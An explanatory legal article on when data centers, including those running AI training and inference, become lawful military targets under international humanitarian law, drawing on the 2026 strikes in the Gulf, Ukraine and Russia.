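# Data centers as military targets under international humanitarian law

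## Which rules apply to a strike on a data center?

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits what armed forces may attack in war and how they may attack it. It protects people who take no part in the fighting, or who have stopped taking part, and it restricts weapons and tactics. It is also called the law of war, the law of armed conflict, or *jus in bello*.

The main treaty on targeting dates from 1977 and does not mention data centers, the buildings full of networked computers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence. Lawyers therefore apply the same general rules that cover bridges, warehouses and refineries. The question became practical in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published that month on the online law forum Just Security, describes the strikes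 as perhaps the first by a warring state on commercial data centers.

### Two separate bodies of law

A different body of law, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may go to war at all. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another (Article 2(4)), except in self-defence (Article 51) or when the Security Council authorizes it (Chapter VII). The ICRC prefers the name *jus contra bellum*, or law against war, in its online casebook because the modern rule is a ban.

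Whether a state may lawfully go to war is a separate question from whether a particular strike complies with IHL. Suppose a state invades its neighbor without legal justification, and its first missile destroys an army command bunker in an empty field. The war is illegal, but the choice of target does not violate IHL. If the neighbor responds by bombing a data center that serves only banks and schools, it violates IHL even though it is fighting in lawful self-defence.

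The ICRC gives three reasons for keeping IHL separate from the law on when states may use force. First, at least one side has broken the ban on force in nearly every war between states, so if that breach made IHL inapplicable, the rules would almost never apply. Second, the people affected by a war did not decide to start it, and they need protection whichever government they live under. Third, warring states never agree on who the aggressor is. This last reason is probably the hardest to answer. Each side would claim to be the victim of aggression, so a rule that released the victim from restraint would release them all.

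The same duties and rights apply to both sides, a principle known as the equality of belligerents. The preamble of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I) rules out any difference in protection based on the origin of a conflict or the causes for which the parties fight. Under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations toward civilians. *The equal application of the laws of war*, an article in the ICRC's journal, rejects the rival view that the more justified side should have wider rights, calling it unsound in conception and impossible to put into effect. Equal treatment can look unfair to a state under attack, but the aggressor is still responsible for the whole war under the UN Charter.

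A claim of self-defence does not make a civilian data center a lawful target, and a strike on a data center does not breach IHL merely because the war is illegal. Just Security therefore examines only Iran's choice of targets and manner of attack, not whether Iran had any right to use force against the UAE and Bahrain.

### When the rules start to apply

The targeting rules of IHL apply only during an armed conflict. Common Article 2 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 covers declared war and "any other armed conflict" between states, even if one of them denies that a state of war exists. The article does not define "armed conflict". According to the ICRC's *How Is the Term “Armed Conflict” Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), the drafters omitted a definition on purpose, because governments had found it too easy to say that they were conducting a police action and not a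 war, and the drafters wanted a test based on facts. The working definition comes from the 1995 *Tadić* decision of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, under which an international armed conflict exists when states resort to armed force against each other.

The ICRC interprets "international armed conflict" broadly. An attack on a state's territory, population or infrastructure is enough to start one, even if that state does not respond with force, and there is no minimum level of violence. The act must be hostile, which excludes accidents and officials acting beyond their authority. It must also be the act of a state, so private persons acting on their own account cannot start one. Selling or giving weapons to a warring state does not start one either.

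If one state uses force on another's territory without its consent, the ICRC holds that the two are in an armed conflict, even if the attacker says it is fighting someone else. This matters for cloud computing because a company that serves one country's armed forces may keep its servers in another country. When Iran began launching drones and missiles at its neighbors on February 28, some of its targets were American military facilities, and one could have argued about the rules for fighting an enemy on neutral territory. Other targets, including the data centers, were not American military facilities. Just Security concludes that the bombardment "undeniably" started an international armed conflict between Iran and each of the two host states.

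Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026), in *Beginning of International Armed Conflict in the Case of Targeted Killing*, call this low threshold the "first shot" theory, trace it to the Red Cross lawyer Jean Pictet's 1952 commentary, and describe it as the majority opinion. The best-known dissent came from a committee of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers. The committee held that violence must be organized and intense, even between sovereign states, before the peacetime rules give way (ILA 2010). In an armed conflict a state may kill without warning and detain without trial, and the committee did not want a border clash to give states those powers. On this view, a single unanswered raid on a data center would not begin an armed conflict.

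There is also a textual objection. *Confuse the law, protect the aggressor*, a University of Birmingham blog post, points out that common Article 2 expressly extends the Conventions to an occupation that meets no armed resistance. On this argument, the drafters would have mentioned other one-sided uses of force if they had meant to cover them.

The main reply is that if a conflict began only once the fighting became heavy, a soldier captured in the first skirmish would have no claim to prisoner-of-war status. The ILA committee tried to answer this by suggesting that IHL could govern a first strike even if the strike did not count as an armed conflict. Askary and Hosseinnejad reasonably find this confusing, since the purpose of asking whether a conflict exists is to learn whether IHL applies. They also describe a compromise by T.D. Gill, in which the protective rules would apply at once and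 the full powers of war only later. Askary and Hosseinnejad themselves make an exception to the first-shot rule only for the killing of a state's soldiers in a third country, and keep the rule for attacks on a state's own territory.

The disagreement matters most for an isolated raid and much less for the wars of 2026, in which the parties have exchanged fire repeatedly. For a strike on a building in another state's territory, the ICRC's reading has wider support. Experts generally agree that a cyber operation with physical effects like those of a bomb would start an armed conflict, but the ICRC considers the law unsettled when the operation only disables digital infrastructure.

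The threshold for international humanitarian law to apply is higher when one side is an armed group rather than a state. The group must be sufficiently organized, and the violence must reach a certain intensity, which a single strike is very unlikely to reach.

No central authority decides when a conflict has begun or ended, so the parties must judge this themselves. According to the ICRC, a conflict between states lasts until military operations have come to a general close and the situation is stable enough to reasonably rule out renewed fighting. An interim ceasefire, like the one between Iran and its opponents that collapsed before July 2026, does not meet that standard, so IHL would still apply to a strike carried out during it.

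### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules mainly determine whether an attack is lawful. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is, roughly, an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage; every other object is civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians and give warning where circumstances permit. The defender must do what it can to keep civilians under its control away from the danger.

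The first question is whether the target is a military objective. Just Security's July 2026 primer, *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, explains that if it is not, attacking it is unlawful and no further analysis is needed. The attack remains unlawful even if it is carried out carefully and harms no civilians.

### Where the rules come from, and whom they bind

Articles 48 to 58 of Additional Protocol I set out these rules, but the treaty binds only the states that have joined it. A United Nations list from June 2024 shows Russia as a party since 1989 and Ukraine since 1990. The six Arab monarchies of the Gulf joined between 1983 and 1988, and Jordan joined in 1979. The list does not show Iran, Israel or the United States as parties to the treaty. Iran and the United States signed it but never ratified it.

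Different law therefore governs the two big wars of 2026. The Protocol applies between Russia and Ukraine. In the war between Iran and the United States, Israel, Jordan and the Gulf Arab states, neither Iran nor its two main opponents, the United States and Israel, have joined the Protocol. Customary law governs that war, meaning the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because the main rules overlap. The International Court of Justice has called distinction a "cardinal principle" of customary law, and Just Security reports that states universally agree it binds them all and universally accept the Protocol's definition of a military objective.

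Customary law has no official text, so lawyers work from documents written to state it. Four of these documents come up constantly in arguments about data centers, but none is itself binding law.

The ICRC's 2005 study is the broadest statement of customary IHL. It sets out 161 rules and the state practice behind them, and the ICRC keeps the collection of practice up to date. Lawyers cite the study almost as if it were a code, but each rule's authority depends on the practice behind it, and governments sometimes disagree with the ICRC. For instance, the ICRC regards most of the Protocol's article on objects indispensable to civilians' survival as customary, but the United States accepts the ban on starving civilians, though not every part of the article.

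The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* records how one government interprets the law and cannot bind any other. It is useful because the United States is not a party to the Protocol. Where the manual adopts the Protocol's definition of a military objective, the United States can hardly dispute that the definition applies to its own strikes. The manual treats a wider range of economic targets as lawful than most states accept.

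In the *Tallinn Manual*, a group of experts examined how existing law applies to cyber operations. It matters here because it covers networks and data, which the older texts never mention. States feel free to depart from it. For example, a 2019 French government paper openly declines to follow the manual on what an attacker should do when it doubts whether a civilian object is in military use. The legal toolkit of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence center, reproduces the paper in its entry *Military objectives*.

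The last source is a 2017 study of targeting by an International Law Association group, separate from the committee that wrote on the threshold of armed conflict. Its authority rests on its arguments and its members' reputations. In a passage quoted by Just Security, the group saw no reason to think that states outside the Protocol have more latitude in deciding what counts as a military objective. This conclusion is relevant to Iran, Israel and the United States.

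### What a data center is

A data center is a building or group of buildings that holds racks of servers, the computers that store data and run programs for users elsewhere. Cables connect the servers to one another and to outside networks. The servers need a large, steady supply of electricity, usually from the public grid, with batteries and generators as backup. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs a cooling system. Without cooling, the servers soon have to shut down.

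One company often runs a data center while others use its computers. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services rents out storage and computing power, and one site may serve a bank, a hospital, a food-delivery app and a government ministry at the same time. Other sites have a single user. South Korea's armed forces, for example, have their own data center for defense documents and operational plans. Outsiders rarely know who the tenants of a shared commercial site are, and according to Just Security, information about the services a particular center hosts is seldom available.

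Providers commonly keep copies of data at several sites, so that a fire or a hack at one of them does not destroy the data or stop the service. In a war, these copies reduce what civilians lose if a strike destroys one site. They also reduce what the attacker gains, because the enemy's armed forces can keep working from another copy. The size of both effects depends on where the copies are and whether the remaining sites have the capacity to take over.

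AI computing is further divided into training and inference. In training, many specialized chips work for weeks or months to build a model, adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. The owner can then copy the resulting files to other sites. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or analyze an image. Training can take place far from users, but distance matters more for inference in urgent military tasks because data takes time to travel. According to Just Security, armed forces therefore often try to put computing close to the point of use, or even in the weapon system itself. The same chips can often do both jobs, so a site that trained a model may be running it, or something quite different, a few months later.

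## Which data centers have been attacked, and what reasons were given?

Between March and December 2026, drones and missiles struck data centers in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Iran, Ukraine and Russia. Most of the sites belonged to commercial companies. Iran and Russia said the sites they hit were helping enemy forces. Ukraine mainly said it was answering Russian strikes on its own data centers. Reporters have not independently confirmed military use of any particular building. For several of the strikes below, the attacker's statement is the only evidence.

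| Date (2026) | Site and operator | Damage and time out of service | Attacker's stated reason | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two Amazon sites, UAE | Both offline; one still mostly offline in September | Support for enemy military and intelligence work | Press; Amazon has acknowledged losses |
| About March 1 | Amazon site, Bahrain | Offline; still mostly offline in September | Same, but intent uncertain | Press |
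| March 11 | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Missile hit; extent unknown | None known | Press; attacker apparently the US or Israel |
| April 1 | Amazon site, Bahrain | Extent unknown | Followed a threat against US companies | Press |
| April 2 | Oracle site, Dubai | Extent unknown | Followed the same threat | Iranian state media only |
| Sept. 25 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage; services ran from backup sites | Handling of intelligence data | Operator |
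| Sept. 26 | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown | Handling of intelligence data | Press |
| Sept. 27 (date of claim) | Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Kyiv | Extent unknown | Internet service for Ukrainian troops | Russian ministry only |
| Sept. 28 | Ukrtelecom and DreamLine, Kyiv | Extent unknown | Support for Ukraine's army | Russian state media only |
| Sept. 29 | Bi-mobile and Parkovyi, Kyiv | Extent unknown | None specific | Russian ministry only |
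| Oct. 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, complete shutdown | Response to Russian strikes | Both sides |
| Oct. 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out | Response to Russian strikes | Drone maker and press |
| Oct. 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Fire, operations halted | Response to Russian strikes | Press |
| Oct. 11 (date of claim) | Unnamed sites, Ukraine | Extent unknown | Use by Ukraine's military | Russian ministry only |
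| Oct. 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Operator says services normal | Response to Russian strikes | Operator |
| Oct. 18 | VK, near St. Petersburg | Operator says services normal | Response to Russian strikes | Press |
| About Oct. 23 | Russian Finance Ministry, Gorodets | Damage; extent unknown | Response to Russian strikes | Press |
| Dec. 2 | Unnamed operator, Dnipro | Extent unknown | Processing of intelligence and satellite images | Russian ministry only |

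### The Gulf and Tehran

Before dawn on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. Iranian fire also hit an AWS site in Bahrain. All three went offline, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, and the outages interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

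More than six months later, one AWS site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline. AWS had told customers to move their data to other regions and had set no date for finishing the repairs, according to *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that the user BenLurkin excerpted on a web forum. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says AWS announced in September that it could not restore access to the data and resources at two of the three sites. The buildings may reopen, but customers who kept no copy of their data elsewhere have probably lost it.

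Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said that the data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities, according to a doctoral researcher's analysis that Georgia Tech republished. According to Kahn, the Iranian news agency Fars similarly wrote on Telegram that Iran had deliberately hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in such activities. Taken literally, this means that Iran attacked the site to find out what it did, rather than because it already knew the site was in military use, but the wording may only be a clumsy translation.

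Iran may not have aimed at the Bahrain site. The Georgia Tech analysis treats the two strikes in the UAE as deliberate but is less sure about Bahrain, even though Bahrain is the site that Fars explicitly claimed. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels, so the few hits on data centers do not prove much about intent by themselves. The analysis suggests that Iran may have hit the data centers because they were easy to hit, to punish the UAE for its ties with Washington, or to unsettle the world economy. But Iran's later conduct makes it hard to believe that the hits were purely accidental. About ten days after the first strikes, an Iranian news agency described big technology companies' data centers in the region as "enemy technology infrastructure", and on March 31 state media threatened a list of American companies.

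The Georgia Tech analysis relays two more reports that followed that threat. The Financial Times reported that a drone from Iran hit one of Amazon's sites in Bahrain on April 1. Iranian state media, the only source for the second report, then claimed an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai on April 2.

The evidence of military use concerns Amazon as a company more than these buildings. The US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, and several news organizations reported that it used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran. Kahn's conclusion that the line between commercial cloud computing and military operations has largely vanished may be true of the industry, but it does not show what was running in Abu Dhabi or Bahrain. According to Georgia Tech, military use of Claude usually goes through a secure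 AWS cloud built for secret government data. Just Security pointed out in March that US rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the United States or on Defense Department bases. Storing it at Amazon's Gulf sites would have needed special authorization. Just Security said it knew of none, though an authorization could be secret. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and nobody has shown publicly that the strikes affected American military computing.

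On March 11, a missile also hit a data center in Tehran belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah, according to a Jerusalem Post report cited in the Georgia Tech analysis. American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile, but the analysis does not identify which, and it gives no official reason for the strike.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Sources differ on when Russia began to attack data centers in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) dates the attacks from mid-September, citing media reports, while the independent Russian outlet Meduza dates them from late September. The earliest strike described in detail was on September 25, when Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data center of the telecom company Datagroup. The strike damaged the center, but Datagroup said all its services kept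 running from backup sites. The next day, a strike on another office building forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports both strikes.

Most of the other Kyiv strikes rest on Russian statements:

- Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, a large mobile operator. The Russian Defense Ministry announced these strikes on September 27, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026).
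- Ukrtelecom and DreamLine, in Sputnik's *Russian Drones Hit Ukrtelecom and DreamLine Data Centers in Kiev Overnight* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet.
- Bi-mobile and Parkovyi, which the ministry said it had struck overnight before September 29, according to Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026).

Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reported on October 8 that Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight companies since late September. This gives some support to the general picture from the Russian and independent reports up to September 29, which also mention eight names. However, these may not be the same eight, and Meduza's count may draw partly on Russian claims.

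Connecting particular explosions with particular data centers is harder. On September 28 a Russian drone struck an office building in the city of Dnipro and caused casualties, but the regional administration did not say which companies had offices there. The same day, a drone strike in Kyiv set fire to a building of the National Academy of Sciences, killing one person and injuring three, according to the mayor. An Ukrtelecom office is nearby, and Sputnik had already claimed an overnight hit on an Ukrtelecom data center, but Meduza does not say what the drone was aimed at.

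The Russian ministry's reasons changed from one day to the next. On September 26 it said the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces." On September 27 it said that the Omega Telecom and Kyivstar sites supplied soldiers with high-speed internet, and that the strikes had put those soldiers on an involuntary "digital detox." A telecom company's data center could carry soldiers' internet traffic without processing intelligence. Ukrainian soldiers very likely do use commercial networks, as almost everyone in the country does. But in the statements these outlets report, the ministry offered no evidence of what any one building was doing.

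The ministry's joke about a detox also leaves some doubt about whom the attack was meant to affect. According to Xinhua, the joke referred to military personnel. But the ministry's social media post, as Meduza describes it, showed a drone with the words "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", and did not mention soldiers. Some Kyiv residents had lost their internet access just before the post.

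Russia's later claims have even less support. Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026) relayed a ministry statement of October 11 about overnight strikes on data centers, ports and ships. In its latest claim, the ministry said its drones hit a data center in Dnipro on the night before December 2, and that Ukraine's armed forces actively used the site. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian technology press report, relies on the ministry in saying that the site processed intelligence data and satellite images. This is the most specific account Russia has given of military work at any of these sites, but it comes only from Russia and may not be accurate.

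### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

Ukraine's October strikes are better documented because Russian operators and users reported the effects. On October 8, Ukrainian drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, owned by Yandex, one of Russia's largest internet companies. Yandex's services include search, taxis, payments and cloud computing. The site shut down completely, and nobody was hurt. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that Yandex told cloud customers about a power outage but did not mention drones. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal.

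Drones hit a second Yandex data center, in Kaluga, on October 9. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones, said they disabled several modules of the site, which it described as Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also describes several Kaluga modules as completely out of action, but it may rely on a related source. Xinhua cites Ukraine's General Staff only for strikes on other targets, including a plant that makes missile fuel components.

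A third Yandex data center, in Vladimir, caught fire after a strike on October 11. Thousands of people in a suburb of the city also lost electricity, according to the Ukrainian news article *"Добрі" дрони поцілили уже в третій дата-центр "Яндекса"* (Костенко, 2026). By October 12, the sites in Sasovo and Vladimir had both stopped operating. Meduza and the Associated Press count six Yandex data centers, which makes these three sites half of the total, while Antoniuk counts five.

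On October 14, Ukrainian drones attacked a data center at Balakovo, in the Saratov region, owned by Russia's largest bank, Sberbank. A Reuters story on the American news site KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, calls it the biggest data center in Russia. Sberbank confirmed the attack but said all its systems were working normally. The site is close to a hydroelectric plant and to the nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity. Reuters found no reports of damage to either plant.

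Four days later drones struck a data center near St. Petersburg that serves VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. Its owner, VK, also said everything was working normally, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026). But in LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications lists disruptions at VK among the effects of the October strikes. Each side has an interest in its version because the companies want to keep their customers and the Centre, which presents Ukraine's case to the public, wants the strikes to look effective.

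In the last October strike in these reports, drones damaged a Russian Finance Ministry data center at Gorodets, east of Moscow. The center reportedly holds tax databases and other state registers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* cites a Russian report that it is one of the tax service's two key data processing centers, which work as a pair in different places. The extent of the damage is unclear, and the second center may hold the same data. On October 23 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that a drone attack on Gorodets had injured three people. This was probably the same attack.

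Ukraine's leaders presented the campaign as a response to Russia's. "We hit back. I can't give you all the details," President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists after the Sasovo strike, Meduza reported. The Centre for Strategic Communications calls the October operation a mirror response to attacks on Ukrainian telecoms and data centers. In the quoted remarks, Zelensky does not mention Russian military use of the Yandex site, and the reports on the Sberbank, VK and Gorodets strikes do not identify military users either.

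Two other explanations have appeared, but neither is quite a stated reason for the strikes. Reuters wrote, as its own interpretation, that they appeared to target Russia's ambitions in AI. Zelensky said afterwards that there was less hatred and provocation on social media because fewer bots were active, and cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 percent of its usual level. These last two claims concern the strikes' effects, and do not establish that Ukraine chose the sites to reduce bot activity or that the Russian state was running the bots from them.

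### Repair times and lost data

Yandex lost about 115 megawatts of data center capacity, according to Kommersant's *С какими последствиями атак на ЦОДы столкнулись операторы центров* (2026). Before the attacks, demand in Russia already exceeded supply by 150 to 200 megawatts, so Yandex's customers could not easily rent space elsewhere.

Experts told Kommersant they expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months. The Associated Press found a wider range of opinion, with most experts predicting months and possibly years. Yandex had practised for the loss of one data center, but Ukraine hit three within four days. At the end of October the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

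Yandex restored much of the data before the buildings. On November 10, about a month after the strikes, it said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of the data customers kept in its cloud. The other 2.84 percent is permanently lost because the strikes wrecked the equipment and those customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex says customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing.

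Ukraine seems to have fared better with its most important data because it had stored that data on servers in allied European countries before the strikes. Russian rules require data to stay inside Russia, where Ukrainian drones can reach it.

### Damage to AI computing

Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, were all at data centers that Ukraine hit. Two were in Sasovo. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026) places the machines in Sasovo and Vladimir, so the third was presumably in Vladimir. Yandex uses them to run its services and to train AI models, including its language model YandexGPT.

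For more than two weeks, Yandex did not say what had happened to the three data centers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reports that computing specialists told the science outlet T-invariant in mid-October that fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three. They said cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks set Russia "far behind in the AI race."

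On October 26 Yandex announced that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved all three to new sites. Its account deserves some weight because the company could inspect the machines, while the specialists had been estimating from outside. But Yandex also had customers and investors to reassure. The forecasts of a setback lasting years now look too confident, because they assumed damage that the company denies.

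Yandex said its supercomputers were undamaged, but they were evidently not yet running on October 26. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company on what they would do "once brought back online." By then, the two in Sasovo had been without a working site for 18 days. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company who told Forbes Russia that the three work independently and can be housed in different places. This probably helped, because Yandex could set them up wherever it found room.

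The hardware was also several years old. Chervonenkis fell from 19th in the world rankings in 2021 to 101st by October 2026, and Yandex has said that its supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020. But Western sanctions would have made replacements slow and expensive to obtain. Before any of the strikes, Sberbank's chief executive had named the difficulty of buying modern chips as the main reason Russia lagged in AI.

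Any loss at Balakovo would mostly be of planned computing capacity. Russian state media reported in 2024 that the site would house the country's biggest supercomputer, due to start operating in 2027. Sberbank's most advanced existing machine is in Moscow. When Reuters reported on the strike, the bank had said that its services were normal, but not whether the strike had damaged any supercomputing equipment.

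In the Gulf, the visible effect on AI is on construction plans. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt data center complex in the UAE. By mid-September it had not signed a lease, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal article, and the deal appeared to have stalled. The article says the attacks have made it harder for Gulf states to pitch themselves to AI companies, but it does not show that the attacks caused this delay.

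## When does a data center become a lawful target?

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for a military objective. An object must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralization must also offer the attacker "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A data center that fails either condition is a civilian object, and attacking it is unlawful.

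The amount of civilian work at a site does not affect whether it meets these conditions. Michael Schmitt, the professor of international law who wrote Just Security's July primer, gives the example of a power plant that supplies a military command post. The plant contributes effectively to military action even if civilians use nearly all of its electricity. By the same reasoning, a data center with one military customer and a thousand civilian ones can be a military objective. The civilian customers matter at the next step, when the attacker weighs the harm to them against the military gain.

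### Effective contribution

An object contributes by its *nature* when its inherent character is military, as with a warplane or an air defense system, even if nobody is using it. Schmitt holds that civilian infrastructure can never qualify, but the Harvard manual on air and missile warfare suggests that oil installations and main transport routes can. The disagreement matters because status by nature is permanent, unlike status by use, which lasts only as long as the use. If cloud data centers were military by nature, an attacker would not need to find out how any of them was being used. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, consider it unlikely that they are military by nature in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They make an exception for buildings and support systems that form an integral part of military infrastructure.

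*Location* concerns the military importance of a place. A bridge can qualify, for instance, because destroying it would cut off the enemy's supplies. Alcala and Nasu would apply this criterion to a data center on a military base. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, would apply it to one that is inside a secure military area and does computing for forces nearby. In practice, such data centers would nearly always qualify by their use as well.

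*Purpose* means intended future use, which requires its own evidence. Most disputes about data centers concern *use*, meaning what the site is doing now.

Lawyers disagree about how close the connection between the object and the fighting has to be. Under the US *Law of War Manual*, the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate", but the International Law Association's study group requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Both agree that the connection has to be real. In their March analysis of the Amazon strikes for Just Security, Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt call the threshold relatively low. Logistics and supply count as military action, but the enemy's political and economic goals do not.

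### Definite military advantage

The US manual describes a definite advantage as "concrete and perceptible", though it need not be immediate. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol rules out attacks that offer only potential or indeterminate advantages, and says commanders should have enough information to recognize such attacks.

An object that meets the first condition usually meets the second, because striking something that helps the enemy's forces tends to weaken them. But suppose a data center runs the planning software for a single air base, and the attacker has already destroyed the base's aircraft and runways. The planners may still be using the software, but destroying the data center would probably not affect the fighting.

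Both conditions must hold at the time of the attack. If the military use of a civilian building stops, and nobody has reasonable grounds to expect it to resume, the building becomes a civilian object again. Schmitt considers this an important limit in long wars, because intelligence goes out of date.

The limit is especially important for cloud computing. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) points out that providers can reroute work from one site to another according to demand. Outsiders cannot easily see them do it. An army can move a program to another city remotely, whereas emptying a warehouse takes trucks and time.

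A case from before the 2026 strikes shows how status can lapse. Israel's Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model. Klonowska and Schmitt date Microsoft's decision to cut off the unit's access to October 2025. Before then, the buildings that did this work were probably making an effective contribution to Israeli military action. Afterwards that reason for treating them as military objectives was gone, even though the buildings and their owner were the same. (An attack on Dutch soil would also have raised questions about the Netherlands' position outside the conflict.)

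### Which kinds of computing count

The table applies the two conditions to five kinds of work. It assumes that the attacker has reliable information about the site.

| Work at the site | Effective contribution? | Definite advantage from a strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing military intelligence | Yes | Usually; disputed if working copies exist elsewhere |
| Running targeting or planning software | Yes | Usually |
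| Serving an AI model to soldiers | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Holding payroll records | No for unrelated civilian staff; doubtful for soldiers | Doubtful at best |
| Having once trained a model now in military use | No | No |

Klonowska and Schmitt treat the contribution to military action as self-evident when a data center holds or analyzes intelligence for the armed forces, helps to plan operations or runs military AI.

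Serving an AI model to soldiers is a present use of a data center, since the site runs the model each time a soldier sends it a question. Soldiers may use a general-purpose model for tasks that contribute to military action, such as identifying targets or planning supply convoys, and for tasks that do not, such as writing personal messages. The same servers may handle both. An attacker would therefore need to know something about the tasks, not just that some users are soldiers.

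A strike on a data center that only processes soldiers' pay would probably be unlawful. Klonowska and Schmitt exclude from lawful targets a center that only stores personnel data on civilian government employees who do nothing to maintain military capabilities, such as park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. They do not discuss soldiers' pay. An army that cannot pay its troops will eventually have trouble, which might satisfy the loose American test for a contribution. But the link would be hard to call proximate, and late pay is unlikely to change an operation in any way that an attacker could foresee.

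Past training alone does not make a data center a lawful target. Klonowska and Schmitt require current or planned military use, which excludes a center that only trained a language model before the armed forces adopted it. The Intercept (2026) asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, about an Amazon data center in Indiana. Anthropic built Claude, the model that the United States reportedly used in its strikes on Iran, partly with 500,000 chips at that center. Kalpouzos said that the site's status depends on the facts at the moment of the attack. It could become targetable if it were then training the model that the military uses, for example to improve how the model classifies objects.

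Once the owner has copied the finished model elsewhere, destroying the data center that trained it does not stop soldiers from using it. Kalpouzos's example of current training is fairly narrow, because classifying objects has an obvious military application. It is less clear whether a site is a lawful target if it is making general improvements for all of the model's customers and the armed forces are only one of them.

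### Defense contracts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all supply the Pentagon through a program called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, but the contract does not make all their buildings military objectives. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that the building attacked must itself serve the armed forces, regardless of Amazon's contractual relationship with the military. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, similarly told The Intercept that legality depends on "the specific facility, at the specific moment".

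The contract may even indicate that the military work is done somewhere other than an ordinary commercial site. Microsoft reserves certain groups of data centers for the Defense Department alone, and The Intercept reports that Amazon offers similar ones. Kalpouzos considers a center that supports the Pentagon program targetable, but many of the companies' other centers are not used for such work. Military and commercial work are not always separated, however. Google says the Pentagon uses both its general public cloud and isolated networks, depending on how sensitive the data are. An attacker who knows only that a company has a defense contract therefore cannot tell whether a particular shared building is used for military work.

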